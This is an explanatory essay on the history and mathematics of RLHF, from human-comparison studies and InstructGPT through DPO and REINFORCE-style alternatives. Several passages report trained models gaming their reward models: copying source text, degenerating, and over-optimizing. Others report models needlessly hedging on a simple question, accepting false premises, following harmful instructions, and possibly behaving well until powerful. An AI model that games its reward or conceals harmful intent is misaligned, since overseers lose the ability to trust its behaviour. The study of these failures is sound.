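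Summarization needed far more data and worked less well. After training on 60,000 human choices, the model beat human-written reference summaries 96 percent of the time on Reddit posts and 84 percent on news articles. Ziegler and colleagues found this worrying. The model mostly copied, lifting whole sentences from the source 71 percent of the time on Reddit and 98 percent on news. It skipped greetings and other useless openings, but people still slightly preferred a summary made up of the first three sentences.

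Copying kept most of the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each set and found that 26 and 29 made only claims supported by the source, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human summaries. But the researchers had not meant to reward copying, and the model learned it because the labelers did. The instructions had not told the labelers to penalize copying, and the researchers suspect that some labelers looked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. The labelers agreed with the researchers on the best of four outputs only about 40 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent among the researchers themselves and 25 percent by chance.

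A programming error caused another failure. A change to the code reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty that keeps the text natural. Labelers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write nothing else, however innocent the opening. Its English remained fluent. The researchers were asleep while the model trained and discovered the problem only when training ended.

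### The penalty for leaving the starting model

A language model that maximizes only a reward model's score soon stops writing language. In one of the team's tests without any safeguard, the continuation of a love scene included "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The reward model had never seen such text, so its high score for it was meaningless. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward:

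$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the output and $r$ is the reward model's score. The model in training is $\pi$, and $\rho$ is the model that it started from, which never changes. Averaged over the outputs of $\pi$, the logarithm is the KL divergence between the two, so training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \rho)$$

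The number $\beta$ sets how heavily the trained model is penalized for moving away from the starting model. If the trained model produces an output ten times as often as the starting model did, that output loses 0.23 points at $\beta = 0.1$, the value for news summaries, because the natural logarithm of 10 is 2.3. If the trained model always produces a string that the starting model would have produced once in a trillion attempts, each such output loses 2.8 points. That is a heavy penalty, because the team had scaled the scores to have a standard deviation of 1 on the starting model's outputs.

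The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi_{opt}(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If the starting model is equally likely to give either of two outputs, and their scores differ by 1, then at $\beta = 1$ the best policy chooses the better one 73 percent of the time, exactly as often as people do. This rises to 88 percent at $\beta = 0.5$ and to more than 99.99 percent at $\beta = 0.1$. With a small $\beta$, the model therefore almost always chooses the better output even when people prefer it only moderately, as long as the starting model might have written both.

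### Why this is not TRPO's trust region

The language-model penalty and TRPO both limit a KL divergence, but they measure it from different policies. The penalty always measures from the same starting model. TRPO measures each update from the previous policy, as the textbook account in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) makes explicit, and so does the penalized version of PPO. *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) describes that previous policy as the one that collected the latest batch of data, which stays fixed during one update and is then replaced. Given this difference, the shared use of KL divergence doesn't by itself show that the penalty was another inheritance from Berkeley.

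The difference grows with the number of updates. With TRPO's usual limit, an even choice between two actions can shift to about 57–43 in one update and to about 64–36 in the next. After seven updates in the same direction, the policy can be at 91–9. Each update stays within the limit, but the KL divergence from the original policy is now about 0.40. TRPO doesn't limit that total, and it shouldn't for a robot, because an untrained policy is useless and training has to change it a lot. A language model starts with nearly everything it knows about language, so its trainers have good reason to keep it close to the original.

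A trust region and the penalty also have different purposes. A trust region keeps an estimate of the policy's return reliable after an update. The penalty keeps the model's outputs within the range where the reward model's scores are meaningful, and it also preserves variety in the outputs. RLHF with PPO uses both kinds of limit, with clipping to restrain each update and the penalty as part of the reward.

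Ziegler and colleagues credit the penalty to Natasha Jaques and coauthors, who used it in 2017 to tune a model that writes music and in 2019 for dialogue. Ziegler's team does not trace it to TRPO, but for the style tasks they did raise and lower $\beta$ during training to hold the KL divergence near a target, much as one version of PPO adjusts its penalty. The resemblance may reflect shared habits at OpenAI, but it is weak evidence of influence because adjusting a penalty this way is a standard engineering technique.

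### Summaries, 2020

In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues set out to fix the failures of the 2019 study. They again used PPO and Reddit posts, about two thirds of which concerned relationships, but with larger models in the style of GPT-3, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. They sent labelers large batches to judge, retrained on everything collected so far, and repeated the process, instead of gathering judgments continuously during training.

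The researchers also put much more effort into the labelers. They gave new recruits paid training, answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and dismissed the poorest performers. Labelers now agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time when choosing between two summaries, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73 percent). The labelers spent thousands of hours making 64,832 comparisons.

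People preferred the summaries of the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to summaries written by people 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries. For the 6.7-billion-parameter version, the figure was about 65 percent even after the researchers corrected for length. That version also wrote good summaries of news articles, although its training with human feedback had included none.

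The correction for length was necessary because the models had learned from the feedback to write longer summaries. The reward model was also biased toward length. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the improved version higher only 63 percent of the time, while people preferred it 76 percent of the time. The researchers also found that optimizing too hard for the reward model's score eventually made summaries worse.

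The study does not show that RL was necessary. The researchers could not afford to collect an equal amount of carefully written summaries for imitation, so they compared training on expensive human judgments with training on ordinary summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts. Part of the gain may have come from the quality of the human data rather than the training method. The PPO stage alone also took about 320 GPU-days for the larger model.

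Two of the advantages over TRPO that Schulman and colleagues had claimed for PPO went unused. Ziegler's team switched off deliberate noise in the network when training the policy. Stiennon's team separated the value network from the policy, because early updates to a shared network damaged the pretrained language model. PPO's main remaining attraction was probably its simplicity, which matters a lot in a network with billions of parameters.

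### InstructGPT, 2022

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, went from one task to almost anything that a customer might type. They collected prompts from people who were trying out OpenAI's models and hired about 40 contractors. The training followed the three stages of RLHF:

| Stage | Prompts | What people did |
|---|---|---|
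| Imitation | 13,000 | Wrote a good answer |
| Reward model | 33,000 | Ranked four to nine of the models' answers |
| PPO | 31,000 | Nothing; the reward model scored the answers |

Ranking saves labor because ordering four answers gives 6 pairs and ordering nine gives 36. The 33,000 prompts therefore yield at least about 200,000 pairs. But pairs from the same ranking are far from independent, and the reward model overfitted when the researchers shuffled them together as independent examples. They solved this by processing all the pairs from each prompt together.

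Training a language model to answer was a much simpler RL problem than training a robot to walk, because each episode ends after one answer. RL researchers call a one-step problem like this a bandit, after the slot machine. The PPO software still treats each piece of a word as a separate action, but nothing happens in the outside world between them. The problem therefore lacks much of what makes RL hard for robots, such as physics and actions with delayed effects.

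People preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3 85 percent of the time. The figure was 71 percent when the researchers gave GPT-3 some examples to get it to follow instructions. People also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3, which is more than 100 times as large. On tasks that should use only the text supplied, such as summaries, the InstructGPT models' answers contained made-up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

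A better test of whether RL mattered is to compare InstructGPT with the model that had gone through the imitation stage only. People preferred InstructGPT about 73 percent of the time. The reward model and PPO together therefore added a good deal to imitation, although we can't tell from this figure how much came from PPO and how much from the extra human judgments. The additional training used less than 2 percent of the computing that had gone into GPT-3.

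Ouyang and colleagues list many failures. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model gave theories as if the premise were true. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin, it answered that there were too many factors to say. The researchers suspect they caused the second failure by telling labelers to reward answers that admit uncertainty. Training also made the model worse at some standard tests of reading and translation. Mixing in some of GPT-3's original training on ordinary text reversed most of that loss, and worked better than increasing the KL penalty.

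InstructGPT's most serious limitation was that it usually followed instructions, even when this could cause harm. During training, the labelers put helpfulness to the user first. When told to be as biased as possible, the model produced more toxic text than GPT-3. The researchers also acknowledged that they had aligned it to a particular group, mostly English-speaking contractors in the United States and Southeast Asia who worked under instructions from OpenAI's staff and agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time.

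### The authors and the tools they inherited

The four papers have 29 authors between them.

| Study | Authors | Known training in the Berkeley deep RL labs |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Tom Brown, Miljan Martic, Shane Legg, Dario Amodei | None |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Daniel Ziegler, Nisan Stiennon, Jeffrey Wu, Tom Brown, Alec Radford, Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving | None |
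| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Six authors of the 2019 study (Stiennon, Wu, Ziegler, Radford, Amodei and Christiano), joined by Long Ouyang, Ryan Lowe and Chelsea Voss | None |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Primary authors: Long Ouyang, Jeffrey Wu, Xu Jiang, Diogo Almeida, Carroll Wainwright, Pamela Mishkin, Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Ryan Lowe. Others: Sandhini Agarwal, Amanda Askell, Jacob Hilton, Fraser Kelton, Luke Miller, Alex Ray, John Schulman, Maddie Simens, Katarina Slama, Peter Welinder, Chong Zhang | John Schulman |

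Christiano is the only person who worked on all four papers, and his Berkeley doctorate was in theoretical computer science. Half of the people who wrote the 2017 paper worked at DeepMind, so OpenAI's safety team and its rival share the credit for starting the work. Schulman is the only one of the 29 authors whom staff records connect to Abbeel's lab. His only paper of the four is InstructGPT, from 2022, and it does not list him among its nine primary authors. Leike and Lowe led the InstructGPT team.

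The acknowledgements support the same conclusion. Schulman does not appear in those of any of the first three papers. Igor Mordatch, Abbeel's former postdoc, gave ordinary collegial help by reading a draft of the first, as did Alex Irpan, who had worked with Schulman as a Berkeley undergraduate, by commenting on the third.

Schulman had some interest in safety before GPT-3. In 2016 he co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with Amodei, Christiano and three others, and the 2017 study cites that paper in explaining why rewards should be learned from people. But he took part in the experiments that followed only after OpenAI had trained GPT-3. He then co-wrote the papers on WebGPT, a 2021 model that answered questions with the help of a web browser, and on InstructGPT.

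Berkeley's contribution of tools is much clearer. The 2017 study used TRPO, which Schulman and colleagues had developed at Berkeley, to train robots on tasks from Gym. All the language models were trained with PPO. Stiennon's team estimated advantages with GAE, which came from the same Berkeley group. The other main parts came from elsewhere. The comparison model dates from 1952, the method of learning a reward from comparisons came from Akrour, Wilson and others, and the KL penalty came from Jaques and her coauthors.

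It is harder to judge how much these tools mattered. The RL algorithm stayed the same between 2019 and 2020, while the summaries went from copied sentences to text that people preferred to summaries written by people. The later models were larger and their data much better, so the algorithm evidently had not held the earlier study back. Schulman himself said on the podcast TalkRL that the quality of the human data often matters more than details of the algorithm.

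In late 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had made by applying RLHF to a model from the GPT-3.5 series. Schulman told Manke that 30 or 40 friends and family members had tried it beforehand and had liked it but not raved about it. Few people at OpenAI were excited either, because the company had already finished training GPT-4.

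## What the researchers themselves say about the path to RLHF

Three of the people who worked on human feedback at OpenAI have publicly explained why they did so: Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 study; Dario Amodei, his manager at the time; and John Schulman, who took up the method after GPT-3. Most of their accounts date from 2022 or later, when they already knew that RLHF had worked, so an interview that Amodei gave in July 2017 is especially useful.

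### Christiano's first step

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) traces his interest in RLHF to views he held in 2015, when he first posted about it. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people rate its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, then train it to produce highly rated actions. He contrasted this with attempts to formally define human values.

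Christiano expected the simple version of RLHF to run into trouble. People might be unable to judge the consequences of an action, and a system might behave well until it was powerful enough to do serious harm, then act too fast for anyone to correct it. He was more interested in remedies for these problems, such as iterated amplification, in which AI systems help people make judgments they couldn't make alone. But before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments at all, and they had little interest in what might go wrong later. Every remedy he had in mind also involved learning from such judgments, so he worked on RLHF to "facilitate and motivate work on fixes".

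At first he considered using feedback generated by a program, which would have been enough to show that an agent could learn from a practical number of comparisons. Amodei convinced him that feedback from real people would be more compelling. On this account, neither chose the project to get better robots or higher Atari scores.

The plan included language models from early on. In mid-2017 Alec Radford helped Christiano build a prototype with an LSTM, an older kind of network than the transformers used in GPT models, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI around the same time. He wanted to start with RLHF and move on to debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a person judges the result. In 2018 he set up the larger team that later trained GPT-2 on human choices. Christiano had meant to finish a language-model version in the first half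 of 2018, and he now calls his schedule about 2.5 times too optimistic. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team. Some of its members began applying the results to OpenAI's products, an effort that Ryan Lowe eventually led.

### Amodei on wrong goals and bigger models

Amodei spoke to Robert Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, after the first study of human comparisons had come out. He said that if designers incorrectly specify the goal of a video-game agent, a cleaning robot or an AGI, the system can do something unpredictable and therefore dangerous. He wanted to study such problems in systems that already existed, and described his work as thinking about AI "in a more interaction and human-centered way".

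OpenAI's safety team then consisted of Amodei and Christiano, and a third researcher was due to join a few weeks later. Christiano later recalled that Irving arrived in mid-2017, which fits this timing and gives some reason to trust the rest of his chronology.

Amodei also said that OpenAI, like DeepMind, concentrated on RL and on learning across many environments. He had helped with Universe, OpenAI software that let agents play browser games and do tasks on web pages using the pixels on the screen. He saw it as a test bed for safety, because researchers could train an agent on one racing game and watch how it misbehaved in another. So a safety researcher at OpenAI in 2017 worked among people who trained RL agents, and would probably have tested ideas on those agents whatever his background.

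Amodei's background was in physics. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, from March 2022, he described Anthropic's seven founders as empirically minded people, many of them current or former physicists. He listed the original human-preferences study among the work by members of the group.

He later made the stronger claim, in a conversation among Anthropic's founders that the company published, that RLHF was "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because earlier models had not been smart enough for it. The Decoder reports that he similarly described GPT-2 and GPT-3 as originally a by-product of safety research.

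Some of this has good support. Christiano was disappointed by the weak language model in his 2017 prototype, and in 2019 Amodei was already saying that he wanted a model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. But "the whole reason" is probably an exaggeration. Another founder said in the same conversation that the safety team also worked on scaling to forecast AI trends, which would help others take the team seriously. Amodei now runs a company that sells large models, so he has an interest in presenting their growth as safety work. He also has an interest in the credit for RLHF. His website calls him its "co-inventor", although he and his co-authors acknowledged in their 2017 paper that the basic approach was older.

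### Schulman's route through GPT-3

Schulman gave his fullest explanation in a 2022 interview with Robin Chauhan, host of the podcast TalkRL. The interview probably took place before ChatGPT came out, because he described InstructGPT as the model people could try on OpenAI's website. He said that GPT-3 had left him "blown away by how smart it was", and that he then saw making language models useful as the next frontier. He was still very interested in RL, but he wanted more than good benchmark results. An RL algorithm needs a reward, and he asked, "where does the reward function come from?" Somebody has usually coded it up for a benchmark, but in the real world people have to look at what the system did and decide whether it was good.

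Schulman added that language models contain a lot of knowledge but are trained only to imitate text, so developers could improve them a lot by giving them the right objective. His explanation therefore starts with a practical aim, to make GPT-3 useful, and also includes an RL researcher's question about rewards.

Schulman compared RLHF to model-based RL, in which an agent practices against a learned model of its environment. In RLHF, he said, the unknown part of the system is the person who judges the answers, and the reward model stands in for that person. He and Chauhan also discussed a simpler option, generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest score. Chauhan likened it to model-predictive control, a planning method common in robotics, and Schulman agreed. These comparisons are good evidence that Schulman's RL background affected how he described the problem, but weak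 evidence that it affected what OpenAI built, because the safety team had already developed RLHF when he took it up.

One of Schulman's early projects with human feedback, WebGPT, grew partly out of RL. In its first years, OpenAI had a project called World of Bits, which tried to train agents to use a web browser from the pixels on the screen. The researchers abandoned it as premature. After GPT-3, Schulman and his colleagues returned to the idea of the internet as an environment for agents, this time using the text of web pages. They also wanted answers with fewer factual errors than GPT-3's. Schulman said they trained WebGPT with a fairly standard method adapted from earlier work on human preferences. He also told Chauhan that he had not been a core contributor to InstructGPT and had mostly helped with the RL infrastructure and some details of the training.

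In 2023 Manke asked Schulman how he got the idea to apply RLHF to ChatGPT. Schulman credited Christiano and the safety team, who wanted to align models with human preferences. He said he saw the potential of the research and decided to "jump on the bandwagon" around the time OpenAI finished training GPT-3. He called Christiano "another Berkeley alum", though the two had not trained in the same lab.

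In May 2024 Schulman gave a longer history to the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*. He said GPT-2 had not fully convinced him that language models would change everything, but after GPT-3 he and his team switched to working on them. In his account, human feedback was one of the ways to improve these models.

He also said the team chose a chat assistant because people had an intuitive sense of how a helpful robot should behave in a chat. The earlier instruction-following models had a poorly defined task, to continue a text in a helpful way, which confused both the models and the people who labeled the data. Although he was the first author of the PPO paper, he thought an outside developer with access to GPT-3.5 could have come fairly close to ChatGPT without RL, through several rounds in which people edited the model's answers and the model learned from the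 edits. He added that this process would look somewhat like RL.

His later interviews are less informative about motive. Cursor's *John Schulman on dead ends, scaling RL, and building research institutions* (December 2025) opens with a segment called "Speedrunning ChatGPT". TeamDay's *John Schulman* quotes him as saying that, with full hindsight, a few people could have reached GPT-3.5's level in 2018 or 2019. TeamDay credits the interview to Patel, but the remark matches the opening topic of the Cursor episode. The hindsight matters, because in 2019 Schulman himself wasn't yet sure that language models were worth switching to.

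In September 2026, Patel (2026) introduced Schulman in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* as the person who "led the RLHF work that led to ChatGPT". That description is fair for ChatGPT itself but omits the safety team's earlier studies, which Schulman had been careful to credit. The conversation was about the future of AI research and training, and the episode's listed topics do not include the origins of RLHF.

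### Two readings of the same history

The accounts differ in emphasis, and the speakers held different positions when they gave them.

| Date | Speaker | Position at the time | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | Amodei | OpenAI's safety team | Designers may give a system the wrong goal |
| 2022 | Schulman | Researcher at OpenAI | Language models need to be useful, and RL needs a reward |
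| January 2023 | Christiano | Alignment Research Center | Harder alignment methods need a working first step |
| 2023 | Schulman | Researcher at OpenAI | The safety team's research had potential |
| May 2024 | Schulman | Head of post-training at OpenAI | GPT-3 made language models worth his team's time |

One way to read this history is that RL researchers needed a source of reward and found it in human judgment. Schulman's question about where the reward comes from is the best direct support. Amodei's description of OpenAI in 2017 also fits, since a company full of RL agents would eventually need rewards for tasks that nobody could score automatically.

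In an argument below Christiano's retrospective, one critic held RLHF largely responsible for ChatGPT's success and for the race between Google and Microsoft that followed. Christiano replied that other people would have developed RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially, and gave Schulman as an example. He said Schulman was focused on RL and would have moved to language models after GPT-3 even without RLHF. Christiano thought he would then "pretty obviously do this or something else equally good". The critic answered that Schulman also cared about safety, and would have avoided RLHF if someone had convinced him that it removed an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman "wants to make useful stuff".

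Christiano knew Schulman as a colleague, so his guess is some evidence. But he was defending himself against the charge of having sped up AI development, and that defense is stronger if other people would soon have done the same work. The critic also pointed out that Schulman was a poor test case because he worked at the same company as the safety team. A lab with no connection to Christiano's work would have been a better test case.

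The main problem with this reading is that Schulman took up human feedback about three years after the first study, so his need for a reward cannot explain why that study happened.

The alternative reading is that safety researchers needed a way to tell AI systems what people want, and found one in RL. Christiano was writing about training on human judgments in 2015 and started the project at OpenAI two years later. Filan (2021) introduced him as a graduate in learning theory, so he did not come to the problem as an RL specialist looking for rewards. Amodei was talking about wrongly specified goals in 2017, before anyone had used RLHF in a successful product. Schulman also says the safety team started the work to align models with human preferences, though he could easily have claimed more credit for himself.

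Still, the safety researchers did not choose human judgments and an algorithm in entirely separate steps. Christiano's strategy in 2015 was already close to RL, since people would score a system's actions and training would make high-scoring actions more likely. He could have learned to think this way outside the deep RL labs, because his doctoral research included online learning, the study of algorithms that make decisions one after another and learn from the results.

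The two readings fit different years. For 2015 to 2020, the evidence clearly favors the reading that RLHF came from safety researchers who wanted to convey human wishes. The search for a reward helps explain why Schulman joined them after GPT-3, but he gave at least as much weight to making language models useful, which neither reading accounts for.

Schulman and Amodei both stress how hard it is to write down a goal that captures what people want, and Christiano prefers human judgments to formal definitions. Schulman and Christiano also agree that the simple form of RLHF won't be enough for harder tasks. In 2022 Schulman was working on models that criticize other models' answers to help people judge those answers better, which is close to what Christiano and Irving had wanted to do from the start.

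None of the three credits Abbeel's lab with the idea of using human feedback. The closest connection to Berkeley in the interviews is Stuart Russell, who sat on Schulman's thesis committee. Russell argues that AI systems should try to do what people want while remaining uncertain about what that is. Schulman told Chauhan that he totally agreed, and that he saw RLHF as a practical way to get toward the behavior Russell described. But Chauhan had brought up Russell, and Schulman did not say that Russell's ideas led him to RLHF. RLHF also only partly matches Russell's proposal, because a typical reward model gives each answer a single score with no measure of how uncertain that score is.

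### How far to trust these accounts

Christiano published his retrospective about two months after ChatGPT's release, when people in AI safety were arguing over whether RLHF research had done harm, so he had a motive to present that research as the first step in a larger plan. But his 2015 post makes it unlikely that he invented the plan afterwards. He also admits that part of the plan went badly. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working with one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and underestimated the necessary size by a factor of about 100.

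Schulman described the same turning point in 2022, 2023 and 2024. These accounts don't corroborate one another because they all come from him, but the author lists are independent evidence and fit his story. His generosity toward the safety team also makes him more credible. Amodei and other members of the early human-feedback effort had left to found Anthropic, a competitor, so Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, had little to gain from praising their work.

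The biggest weakness is that the evidence comes from so few people. Jan Leike, Abbeel and Joshua Achiam are not among the speakers, but each could test the two readings in a different way. Leike was an RL theorist and a safety researcher when he co-wrote the 2017 study, so he fits both readings. Abbeel was working at OpenAI while Christiano and Amodei were planning that study, and could say whether his group took any interest in it. Achiam's reasons for choosing safe exploration over human feedback would show how someone with Berkeley's RL training saw the choice at the time. Irving and Lowe, who led much of the work on language models, appear only in Christiano's recollections.

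## Experiments that replace PPO with simpler methods

While discussing WebGPT with Chauhan, Schulman said that answering a question is "really like a contextual bandit problem", a one-step problem in which the prompt is the situation and the whole answer is the action. His remark casts doubt on how much his own algorithms matter for chatbots.

TRPO, GAE and PPO mostly address difficulties that come with long episodes. GAE estimates how much each of many actions contributed to a later reward, but a bandit has only one action. TRPO's bound limits the error that arises when a new policy encounters different situations from the old one. In a bandit, the policy doesn't affect which prompts appear, so that error is zero. Small policy updates can still help because the estimates come from a limited sample of answers. But if Schulman's description is right, alignment by feedback may not need the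 tools from his work at Berkeley and OpenAI.

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding members, criticized RLHF in *RLHF is just barely RL*, a post that Willison (2024) quoted on August 8. He compared RLHF with the training of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which was rewarded for winning the game. To train AlphaGo with RLHF, developers would ask people which of two board positions they liked better and train a reward model to imitate this "vibe check". The program would soon find bad positions that the reward model scored highly. For the same reason, Karpathy wrote, developers can run RLHF on a language model for only a few hundred or a few thousand steps. He still thought RLHF was useful, because someone who can't write a good poem can often pick the best of several.

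Schulman's remark is about episode length, and Karpathy's complaint is about the reward. A simpler algorithm should do as well as PPO if short episodes are what set chatbots apart. But if the reward is the weak point, a stronger algorithm won't help much until someone finds a better reward.

### Keeping the best of several answers

Best-of-n sampling, the simplest replacement for PPO, leaves the language model unchanged. The model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. If the model writes a good answer one time in ten, and the reward model always scores good answers above bad ones, the best of 16 answers will be good 81 percent of the time. The method needs human comparisons to train the reward model, but no policy gradient.

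*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) compared best-of-n with PPO. Schulman co-led the project with three others. The model, a version of GPT-3, searched the web with text commands, quoted passages and wrote an answer with references. The team first trained it to imitate about 6,000 human demonstrations, and trained a reward model on about 16,000 comparisons. They then tried to improve on the imitation model with PPO, best-of-n, and both together.

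Best-of-n clearly outperformed PPO. With the largest model, people preferred the best of 64 answers to the imitation model's answer 68 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for the model trained with PPO. Combining the two methods was hardly better than best-of-n alone, so the team left RL out of the versions it went on to evaluate in full. People preferred answers from the strongest of these versions to the human demonstrators' answers 56 percent of the time.

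The comparison favored best-of-n in some ways. Writing 64 answers takes far more computation per question, and it lets the model visit many more web pages before the reward model picks an answer. Nakano and colleagues also point out that their reward model was trained mainly on answers from imitation and best-of-n models, so PPO may have found its flaws more easily. WebGPT was also not a pure bandit problem, because browsing and answering formed "one big RL episode", as Schulman told Chauhan. Still, carefully tuning the imitation model closed much of the gap the researchers had first seen between it and RL.

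A company has good reason to use PPO in a product even where best-of-n gives better answers. PPO adds compute only during training, whereas best-of-64 has to generate and score 64 answers each time a customer asks a question.

### How direct preference optimization works

In 2023, a group at Stanford found a way to train the language model on comparisons without RL and without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from RLHF's objective, the reward minus a KL penalty. Write $\pi$ for the model in training, $\rho$ for the starting model and $\beta$ for the weight of the penalty. For a prompt $x$, the best policy is

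$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is the best one, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Putting this reward back into the objective reduces it to

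$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first part doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ are the same, so $\pi^*$ gives the highest possible value.

Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about $10^{235}$ possible answers of just 50 pieces. But the comparison model that RLHF uses depends only on the difference between two rewards. Write $y_w$ for the answer that a person chose and $y_l$ for the one they rejected. Both answers have the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and it cancels:

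$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\rho(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\rho(y_l \mid x)}$$

The right side contains only probabilities that a language model can supply. DPO therefore puts the model in training in the place of $\pi^*$ and adjusts it until it predicts people's choices as well as possible. The loss to minimize is

$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\rho(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\rho(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

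where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference in reward into a probability.

In the earlier example, two answers are equally likely and people choose one of them 73 percent of the time. The DPO loss is lowest when the model gives the answers exactly the same probabilities as the best RLHF policy, which at $\beta = 0.5$ gives the preferred answer 88 percent.

Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is larger when the model ranks the two answers in the wrong order. A pair gets a weight of 0.05 if the difference inside $\sigma$ is 3 in favor of the chosen answer, and 0.95 if it is 3 in favor of the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting can cause the model to produce degenerate text.

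DPO removes the policy gradient, the value network, the reward model and the need to generate answers during training. It keeps RLHF's objective and the assumption that a hidden score explains people's choices. DPO is therefore evidence that alignment by feedback can work without Berkeley's tools, although its derivation still begins with an RL researcher's statement of the problem. Chelsea Finn, who co-wrote the DPO paper, had also worked with Levine and Abbeel on the network that ran the BRETT robot.

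### DPO's first results

Rafailov and colleagues first tested DPO where they could measure the true reward. They had GPT-2 continue movie reviews and used a program that detects positive sentiment to generate the comparisons. Across 22 training runs with several methods, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every distance from the starting model, even when PPO could use the true reward instead of a learned one.

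Rafailov and colleagues then trained GPT-J, a model with about 6 billion parameters, to summarize Reddit posts, using the human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 compared the results with summaries written by people, and chose DPO's about 61 percent of the time and PPO's 57 percent, each at its best setting. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58 percent of the time. On news articles, which neither model had been trained on, GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries over the human ones 36 percent of the time and PPO's 26 percent.

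The dialogue experiment did not compare DPO with a working PPO model. The researchers tried a publicly available one but couldn't get it to do better than the base model, so they used the best of 128 answers as a stand-in. DPO did about as well as this stand-in. All these models were small by the standards of the time, and PPO is easier to beat because it is hard to tune.

### REINFORCE without PPO's additions

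In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) replaced PPO with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 1992. They argue that PPO's safeguards suit a policy that starts out random, as a robot's does. After the imitation stage, a language model already puts nearly all its probability on a few sensible continuations, so its updates are much less noisy.

They tested this by varying GAE's parameter $\lambda$ and removing PPO's clipping. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and Anthropic's dialogue data, the reward was highest when $\lambda$ was 1, and it fell steadily as they lowered $\lambda$. At 1, GAE no longer accepts bias in exchange for less noise, whereas values a little below 1 had worked best on the Berkeley group's simulated robots. Clipping applied less than 5 percent of the time on average, and training went slightly better without it.

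The researchers then treated each answer as a single action, as in a bandit, and used REINFORCE with the average of past rewards as the baseline. They also tried an extension called REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO). It generates $k$ answers to the same prompt and compares the reward of each with the average of the others:

$$\hat A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

If one of four answers earns 1 point and the others earn nothing, the good answer has an advantage of 1 and the others have −1/3 each. Developers don't need a value network, so they have one fewer large model to keep in memory.

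The team compared these methods, including DPO and RAFT, on Reddit summaries and on dialogue. RAFT trains the model to imitate the best of $k$ answers. The table shows the percentage of the time GPT-4 preferred each method's output to the dataset's reference text.

| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 answers | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RAFT, 4 answers | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
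| REINFORCE with baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

REINFORCE beat PPO in all three columns, but its 23-point lead on dialogue in the last column looks suspicious. The PPO model's dialogue answers averaged only 16 word pieces, compared with 47 for REINFORCE, 61 for RLOO and 104 for DPO, so the PPO run had probably gone wrong. Rafailov and colleagues had also found that GPT-4 tends to prefer longer summaries than people do, unless it is told to favor concise ones. REINFORCE's 3-point lead on summaries is more credible.

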